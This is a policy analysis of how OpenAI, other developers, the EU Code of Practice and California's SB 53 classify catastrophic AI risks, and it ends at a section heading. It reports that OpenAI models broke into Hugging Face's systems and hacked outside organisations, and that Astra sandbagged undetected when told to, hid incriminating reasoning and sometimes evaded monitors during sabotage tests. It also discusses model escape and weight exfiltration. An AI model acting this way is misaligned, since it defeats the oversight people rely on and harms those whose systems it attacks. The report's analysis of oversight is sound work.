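Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI asks how the harm could come about in the planned deployment. It considers separate safeguards for two main routes: a malicious user who exploits the model, and a misaligned model that causes the harm by itself.

OpenAI may argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, OpenAI may argue that the model cannot complete the harmful task alone, or that it reliably follows human values and instructions. It may also argue that people and other AI systems can detect and stop harmful actions, or that the system's design denies the model the permissions and connections it would need to cause harm.

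If the criminal group in the earlier example used a model to black out a city, OpenAI would place the model's ability in its cybersecurity category and look to the safeguards against malicious users. If the model attacked the power company of its own accord, the category would be the same, but OpenAI would look to the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI can therefore rate the ability without predicting who will use it, which is an advantage over schemes that sort by cause first. The case of the grid agent that overloads a line it has wrongly assessed as sound fits neither group of safeguards. Oversight and restricted permissions might still prevent that blackout, but the scheme doesn't require OpenAI to analyse it.

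At the High level, OpenAI's table of thresholds calls only for safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry, but for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in cybersecurity. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to act alone for long periods and break through its technical restraints could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A model with hacking skills and network access can act without a person, while a dangerous answer about biology usually needs someone to act on it.

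OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models only when it judges misuse, but OpenAI's clause applies to a whole capability area and so, on its face, to misalignment as well. A rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model safer from misalignment. The requirement not to meaningfully raise overall risk should rule out the worst uses of the clause, but OpenAI decides whether that requirement is met.

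### Astra, the first model rated Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for an upcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

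OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks.

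OpenAI then had to protect against both attackers who use Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI says that a misaligned model with these skills could cause harm "even in the absence of a malicious user", both during internal development and after release. Google DeepMind's framework lists cyber capabilities under misuse. A Google model with Astra's abilities would therefore reach the cyber level as a misuse risk, and the misalignment safeguards would apply only if it also reached a level in the misalignment group.

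To guard against attackers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added separate systems that screen conversations, and investigates suspicious use afterwards. It sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. It first gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The other safeguards would have to stop the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

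To guard **against the model** itself, OpenAI strengthened alignment training, isolated its research systems more strictly, and set monitors to read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised. It also ran a test modelled on the July incident in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

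These results are evidence about Astra's propensities, which the Critical rating does not measure. They are encouraging, but the first test covers only a repeat of one known failure. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. Even so, they reduce confidence in monitoring, which is the protection OpenAI would depend on if the alignment training had failed in a way that tests missed.

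The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that limits on hacking block some defensive work. The misalignment monitor can pause tasks that have little to do with security, especially long ones. A user whose work stops may therefore have triggered a safeguard against misuse by users or one against misalignment in the model.

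### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On August 18, 2026, between the first warning and the final rating, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a successor to version 2.

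The order of events matters because version 2 has no worked-out standard for Critical models. It commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet one. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and stopped some training for two weeks. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on August 28. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the requirements OpenAI set during those weeks count as a specified standard. The company described them in blog posts, in less detail than the framework gives for High models.

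In the revision, OpenAI wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, and to take more account of the environments in which models work. It also plans to involve outside organisations. As part of the new practice, it already monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

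Under the previous rules, the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was not monitored this way because the company had underestimated it, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Sorting by capability has this weakness in general, because if a developer's estimate is too low, all the protections that depend on it arrive late.

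OpenAI later argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On November 18, it set out its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

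日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how the safeguards emphasized in the November document change between stages. During research, OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone, so it keeps models isolated and monitors them. When employees then use a model for real work, they give it access to the internet, internal messages and source code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, screening systems and monitoring. After release, OpenAI must also deal with users who want to cause harm, so it also investigates patterns across accounts. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

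Sorting risks by stage partly matches sorting them by cause, since the main worry is the model during research, and both the model and its users after release. The match is imperfect because OpenAI already screens its employees' use for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, with the same settings it uses for the public. Google DeepMind asks for less protection against misuse by its own staff.

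OpenAI also has a framework that deals only with misalignment. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases, along with six reports. The company can therefore sort by capability when it rates what a model can do, by cause and stage when it chooses protections, and by cause when it reports incidents.

### OpenAI's framework for legal duties

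OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It serves as both the document that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that signatories of the EU code must have. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer document applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements.

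The newer document also covers smaller disasters. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. And it has four categories, which match the EU code's specified systemic risks:

- **Cyber offence** covers help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious people to carry out.
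- **CBRN** covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents".
- **Harmful manipulation** covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.
- **Loss of control** covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The CBRN category explicitly includes accidents, which is rare in a developer's framework. It would cover a well-meaning researcher who follows a model's advice and releases a pathogen by mistake, but not an AI error outside CBRN, such as the overloaded power line.

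OpenAI's loss-of-control category covers both people's loss of control over a model and a set of harmful acts that can happen while they still have control. It includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The list of crimes comes from SB 53. For example, if an agent stole money from a company's account on its own initiative and an employee noticed and switched it off a minute later, the theft would still fall in the category, even though people never lost the ability to shut the agent down.

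For each category except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offers what public sources offer, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems alone, or carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |
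| CBRN | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of a biological threat without people |
| Harmful manipulation | No concrete tier | No concrete tier | No concrete tier |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Has about the impact of a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade several kinds of detection | Surpasses top experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of control |

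For cyber offence and CBRN, the upper two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Astra's Critical rating should therefore also place it in Tier 3 for cyber offence. The CBRN category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the specific thresholds in Tiers 2 and 3 concern only biology and chemistry, a gap the older framework also has.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on a model's ability to work autonomously and deceive overseers, not on whether it is inclined to do either. One of its examples for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". A very capable model would reach Tier 3 even if its conduct were excellent. The thieving agent above might stay in Tier 1 if it were clumsy and no better than an average worker. The tests of Astra's ability to hide from monitors are directly relevant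 to Tier 2, although evading them "sometimes" falls short of doing so reliably. The safety overview for Astra does not give a tier for loss of control.

Self-improvement, a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework, appears here only as one possible source of loss of control. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the part about self-improvement. But none of the tiers includes a measure of how much a model speeds up AI research, while the Preparedness Framework does.

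OpenAI's text has no concrete tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is exploratory because the field is new, and that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. The company estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is still working out how to assess this one. Its argument makes some sense for influence operations, which may consist of thousands of posts that are harmless one by one, so a test of the model alone could miss the campaign. The argument is weaker for a model that persuades a single person in a single conversation, because a developer can test for that in advance, and Google DeepMind has tried to define a threshold for it. The EU code also asks signatories to define risk tiers.

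### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* date from February, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* dates from August. OpenAI later published a document with the same name as Microsoft's. The table describes the 2025 versions, which the companies may since have revised.

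| Developer | How it sorts risks | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By cause and outcome: malicious use, and loss of control | Covered under loss of control | No category |
| Meta | By harm domain: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks | No category | No category |
| Microsoft | By capability: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | No category; advanced autonomy is the nearest | No category |
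| Amazon | By capability: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research | No category; automated AI research is the nearest | No category |

xAI's scheme comes closest to a division by cause, and it is unusual in using a measure of propensity as a condition for release. For loss of control, xAI set a limit on how often a model lies in a benchmark called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state to be true. The model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. A limit of this kind addresses what a model tends to do, which the tiers of OpenAI's governance framework leave out. But a model that lied in 40% of cases would have passed, and honesty under pressure in a benchmark is only a rough guide to whether a model would resist control.

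Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. It then asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario. If it would, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta does not release it. This test suits misuse, where a person intends harm and the model makes it possible.

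Microsoft and Amazon each track an ability that a misaligned model could exploit, though neither company's framework gives misalignment as the reason. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" means completing expert-level tasks without supervision, including AI research. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research covers models that could replace human researchers, and its examples of the dangers are faster development of CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods. Those examples mainly involve misuse, but the same ability would let a misaligned model influence its successors.

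## How does the EU Code of Practice sort risks?

The four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety and security chapter has two lists. The first contains four risks that every signatory must assess, most of them named for the type of harm. The second is a long list of factors that could contribute to these or other risks, and it includes most of the causes. Signatories put every risk through the same process, whatever its cause.

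The rules come from *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led its drafting. The official copy is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines four "specified systemic risks":

- **CBRN:** risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". This includes making it much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or greatly increasing the impact they could have.
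- **Loss of control:** risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Again this includes making attacks much easier for malicious people or much more damaging, for example by automating the search for weaknesses in software.
- **Harmful manipulation:** risks from enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

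Of the Code's four risks, CBRN and cyber offence are harm domains, loss of control is an outcome, and harmful manipulation is both a method and a harm. Their definitions mention several causes, but none of the four risks is itself a cause.

Only the CBRN definition mentions accidents. The details that follow are about easier access for malicious people and greater impact, so a signatory can learn little from them about how a model might contribute to a laboratory accident.

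The loss-of-control definition lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source of the risk, alongside others such as deception, power-seeking, self-replication, and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. The definition does not require misalignment, so it also covers a model that someone deliberately built to resist shutdown.

The other three definitions all use the word "enabling", which fits a person using a model better than a model acting alone. It is less clear whether a model that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative has "enabled" one. Signatories have to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. That favours reading "enabling" to include models acting alone, since an attack does the same damage whether a person or a model starts it.

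The code's list of risks is wider than most developers' own. Anthropic's four thresholds leave out cyber offence and manipulation, so as a signatory of the code it has to assess both elsewhere. Amazon and Microsoft have also signed, and neither company's 2025 framework covered manipulation.

### Where the causes appear

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and signatories may add more. Of these, 14 are capabilities, such as hacking, long-term planning and evading human oversight, 10 are propensities, and 13 are "affordances and other systemic risk sources". An affordance is something that a model's setup allows it to do, such as use a tool or control a physical system. The last group also includes how a developer releases the model, the number of users and the level of human oversight.

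| Cause | Among the sources | In the specified risks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The number, capacity and motivation of malicious people; how easily someone could remove a model's guardrails or steal it | "Malicious actors" in CBRN and cyber offence |
| Misalignment | Misalignment with human intent or values; disregard for the law; power-seeking; collusion with other AI systems | A possible origin of loss of control |
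| Accident | "Hallucination"; unreliable performance; poor coordination with other AI systems; use of a model for work that doesn't suit it | "Accidents" in CBRN |

The Code lists malicious people under affordances and context because they are part of a model's surroundings. It classes both misalignment and unreliability as propensities, whereas Shah and colleagues put misalignment and mistakes in separate areas.

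A signatory can record deception and error as sources of the same risk, so it doesn't have to settle the difficult question of what a model "knew". For example, if a model might give a hospital false information, the signatory can list both possibilities and continue the assessment.

The disadvantage is that the Code doesn't link any source of risk to a particular safeguard. Signatories use the list of sources mainly to identify risks, and they don't have to sort those risks by source afterwards. A developer that found its model tends to seek power would have to choose "appropriate" safeguards, and so would one that found its model tends to make things up. Google DeepMind's separate lists of safeguards give its developers more direction.

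### The search for further risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material.

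From these, a signatory compiles a list of risks its model could pose. It considers what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk narrows the list. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model. Signatories also consider whether the harm could happen faster than people could respond, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events could cause a disproportionate share of it.

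In the example of the agent that overloads a power line, the blackout falls outside the four specified risks. The list of examples does include major accidents and damage to infrastructure, so the developer should at least consider the case. One badly configured agent on one grid would probably not count as a systemic risk, but the same weakness might count if it were in a model that dozens of grid operators rely on.

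The developer makes that judgement, and two developers could reasonably disagree. The code covers the four specified risks much more firmly than the rest, because no signatory can decide that they don't apply. Threats to fundamental rights are among the less firmly covered risks, although the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists them alongside the four as risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

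### One process for every risk

Once a signatory has identified a risk, it follows the same steps for a biological attack as for a model that escapes control:

1. **Identification.** It takes the four specified risks and adds any others that its search has found.
2. **Scenarios.** It describes ways in which each risk could come about, choosing an appropriate number and level of detail.
3. **Analysis.** It gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert opinion, and tests the model. It then works out the paths to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. After release, it monitors how the model behaves and how people use it.
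4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with criteria that it set in advance and leaves a safety margin.
5. **Mitigation.** If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and goes through the steps again from identification.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.

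The causes matter most when the signatory writes its scenarios. For cyber offence, one scenario could describe a criminal group that uses the model to black out a city, and another could describe the model, acting as an agent, breaking into the power company's systems on its own to finish a task. The chapter doesn't expressly require the second scenario, so a signatory could write only the first and complete the process without examining how its own model might start an attack.

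The Code's testing rules take more than one cause of risk into account. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the malicious people in the risk scenarios. They must also reproduce the tools and software that the developer expects the model to have in ordinary use, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them by underperforming. OpenAI's capability tests, by contrast, mainly imitate an attacker.

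Signatories must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already passed, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The full process is due at least before a company places a model on the market, and again after material changes. Earlier in development, the company can run lighter tests at points it chooses, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. A model used only internally could therefore go a long time without a full assessment, even though Anthropic expects the first dangerous cases of sabotage to arise inside AI companies.

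Developers can follow the same steps and still produce results that are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that this is true of biological risk evaluations, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Developers have also concentrated on ordinary public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users abilities that others don't get. This matters particularly for misuse, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards for biologists needs to know what one malicious or careless biologist could do.

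### Measurable tiers

Under Measure 4.1, signatories must set risk tiers for each specified risk. They define the tiers by a model's capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

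For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It cannot do this for the four specified risks, even if it considers one of them too hard to measure.

OpenAI's public framework has no concrete tiers for harmful manipulation, which seems to fall short of this requirement. But the public document is a summary, and signatories may leave out details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken their safeguards if published. They must give the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, and that version might contain the missing tiers.

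Measure 4.1 also limits how far a developer can rely on propensity. xAI's 2025 limit on how often a model lies under pressure could supplement a capability tier for loss of control, but not replace one. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control fit the rule better because they are based on capability. Both companies must still consider what they learn about a model's tendencies, because they must take account of all the information from the earlier steps when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Two models in the same tier could therefore get different decisions if one had repeatedly tried to evade oversight.

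Capability tiers are less useful for accidents. As a model improves, it may become less likely to give a laboratory worker dangerous advice by mistake, but the same improvement could move it into a higher CBRN tier. That tier would be right for deliberate attacks but might overstate the risk of accidents. A developer could correct for this by estimating the two risks separately, which the measure allows but does not require.

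The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that capabilities will improve after the assessment, that tests missed some of what the model can do, and that people or models will get around the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Some developers have "marginal-risk" clauses that allow them to accept more risk when a competitor has already released an unsafe system. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, by the civil society project CADE. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have some room to take rivals' models into account, but they would have to show that the circumstances were exceptional.

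### Safety and security

The chapter divides safeguards into safety mitigations (Commitment 5) and security mitigations (Commitment 6). Each commitment covers more than one cause of risk, so the division does not separate accidents from misuse, although in many industries safety means protection from accidents and security means protection from deliberate attack.

Safety mitigations must withstand "adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and attempts to retrain a model to drop its refusals, both of which are things a malicious person does. The Code's examples include teaching a model to refuse requests, screening its inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users. Others address misalignment, such as removing training data that might give a model bad tendencies and defending against a model that can undermine its other safeguards.

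Security mitigations protect models and the physical systems that hold them from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each signatory sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these include "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

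The goal must also cover insider threats. The glossary defines these as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to a company's sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks of a model. Security therefore includes misuse (a spy who has joined the research team), misalignment (a model that copies its own weights out of the company) and accidents (an employee who uploads the weights to the wrong place).

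| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Refusals; resistance to jailbreaks; access for vetted users only | Encryption of the weights; background checks; limits on who can reach them |
| Misalignment | Cleaning of training data; defences against a model that undermines other safeguards | Isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out |
| Accident | Screening of outputs, which may catch some errors | Alerts when someone copies the weights to an unapproved device |

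The Code separates safety mitigations, which mostly control a model's behaviour and who can use it, from security mitigations, which mostly protect the weights and the systems around them. This is practical for developers, because securing a data centre against a thief takes much the same work as securing it against a model trying to escape.

This arrangement causes a problem with an exemption from Commitment 6. Signatories do not have to apply the commitment to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a criminal would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but it makes less sense for a misaligned insider. A weaker model with access to its developer's code could still sabotage that code, even when a better model is freely available. Commitment 5 still applies and could require similar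 protections, but the exemption removes the isolation and tampering checks that the chapter specifically lists for insider threats.

### The legal position in late 2026

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission's press release on the final text, says that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof.

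Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list now has 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Many of the signatories are small companies, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models are advanced enough to carry systemic risk.

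The AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fortune (2026) reported shortly before these powers took effect that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation and was adding 38 people to the office. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

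The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. This chapter helps companies meet those duties.

In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a recall as the Act's strongest remedy and considers it new for the Commission to mention one in connection with specific incidents.

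By October the Commission was looking into cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly.

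The chapter supports a broad approach, because signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also commit to reporting serious incidents, including a model copying out its own weights. But the code is a voluntary aid to following the Act and cannot extend it. If the Act turned out not to cover unreleased models, the Commission would have a much weaker basis for penalising a signatory over a model's escape during testing.

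The Commission has since asked both companies for more information. According to a news report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions cover the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Such a change would weaken the evidence behind the whole process, since a developer that cannot follow what its model is doing will struggle to estimate the risk of losing control of it.

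Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to enforce the Act and the code fully. They object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This criticism applies especially to the acceptance step, where each company writes the criteria and judges its own model by them.

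The Commission still publishes the July 2025 text of the chapter and has been adding guidance on how to apply it. Signatories discuss how to apply the chapter in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office presented ways to improve risk assessments with data on how people use a model after release. Such data could help assess the risk of manipulation, where OpenAI expects monitoring to be more informative than tests before release.

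The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) legally interprets Commitment 8, under which companies decide who is responsible for managing systemic risks. The report distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, those who support and monitor the work, and those who provide assurance that it is adequate. Under the chapter, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. These roles apply to systemic risks as a whole, so a company can comply without putting anyone specifically in charge of misuse, accidents or misalignment.

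## How does California's SB 53 sort risks?

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) sorts risks mainly by what a model does. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause very large harm and involves the model behaving in one of three ways. Each kind of behaviour can have more than one cause. The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

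### The definition of catastrophic risk

The text of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

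- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under the act, a risk must meet the harm threshold and involve one of the three kinds of conduct. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these criteria as if any one of them were enough.

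The model only has to contribute materially to the harm, not be its main cause. The definition also lists "storage" among a developer's activities, so it can cover harm from weights stolen from a company's servers.

The single-incident condition is harder to apply, because the act doesn't define an incident. If an agent acting without supervision stole $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court that treated each theft as a separate incident would find that none came near the threshold. The condition also excludes most harm that builds up slowly. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the EU code's four specified risks with no counterpart in California's definition, except where a model deceives or threatens people to get their property.

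### Which causes the definition covers

| Conduct | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | The main case: someone wants the weapon | Possible, if a model offers the help for aims of its own | Unlikely, because the help must concern a weapon |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime | Covered if a person starts the model and then leaves it alone | The main case | Depends on how a court treats intent |
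| Evasion of control | Covered if someone built or instructed the model to escape | The main case | Doubtful, because "evading" suggests more than a fault |

The weapons clause is narrower than the CBRN categories in the EU code and OpenAI's governance framework. It does not cover a researcher who releases a pathogen by accident, because the researcher has not made a weapon.

The clause on cyberattacks and crimes leaves out a large part of ordinary misuse. If hackers use a model to write their code but direct the attack themselves, the attack has human supervision and so seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. This is surprising, because the legislature gave AI-enabled hacking as one of its reasons for the act.

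In its findings, the legislature described catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. This division by cause resembles the headings of the *International AI Safety Report*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), drew on the 2025 edition of that report. It counts false answers, bias and loss of control as malfunctions.

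Of these malfunctions, only loss of control has a clear place in the definition. An unreliable model that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose has malfunctioned, but it has not helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and few people would call its conduct assault. The committee was not entirely consistent about loss of control either, listing it under malfunctions but later describing models' attempts to evade oversight as going "beyond malfunctions". Courts sometimes use a legislature's findings to interpret unclear wording, but the findings don't add a fourth kind of conduct to the definition.

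### Crimes that require intent

Under California law, murder requires malice, and theft requires intent to deprive the owner of property. SB 53 refers to model conduct that would be murder or theft if a human had committed it, but doesn't specify how to apply these requirements to a model.

A court could look at the outward conduct and assume that the imaginary human had the necessary intention. Many accidents would then count, because an agent that mistakenly sends a customer's money to the wrong account has done what a thief does, but without the intent. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, took this approach explicitly. According to the committee's analysis of that draft, *SB 1047* (2024), it covered autonomous conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human undertook it "with the requisite mental state", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't contain.

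A court could instead require something in the model that corresponds to intent. The clause would then cover little more than misalignment, and the state would need the same hard-to-get evidence that is needed to establish misalignment, such as what the model "knew" at the time. As a middle course, the court could infer intent from behaviour, as courts do with people. If an agent planned a transfer in steps, hid it from its user and tried again after a block, the behaviour in its logs would look more like theft than error.

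The wording slightly favours looking at conduct alone, since the comparison is about what a human did. But if courts always assumed the missing intention, nearly any death caused by an autonomous agent could count as murder. The legislature listed murder but not manslaughter, which suggests that it did not want to cover every unintended killing.

This difficulty doesn't affect cyberattacks in the same way, because the act lists them separately from the crimes. But the act doesn't define "cyberattack", and the word "attack" may imply a purpose.

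### Meaningful human oversight

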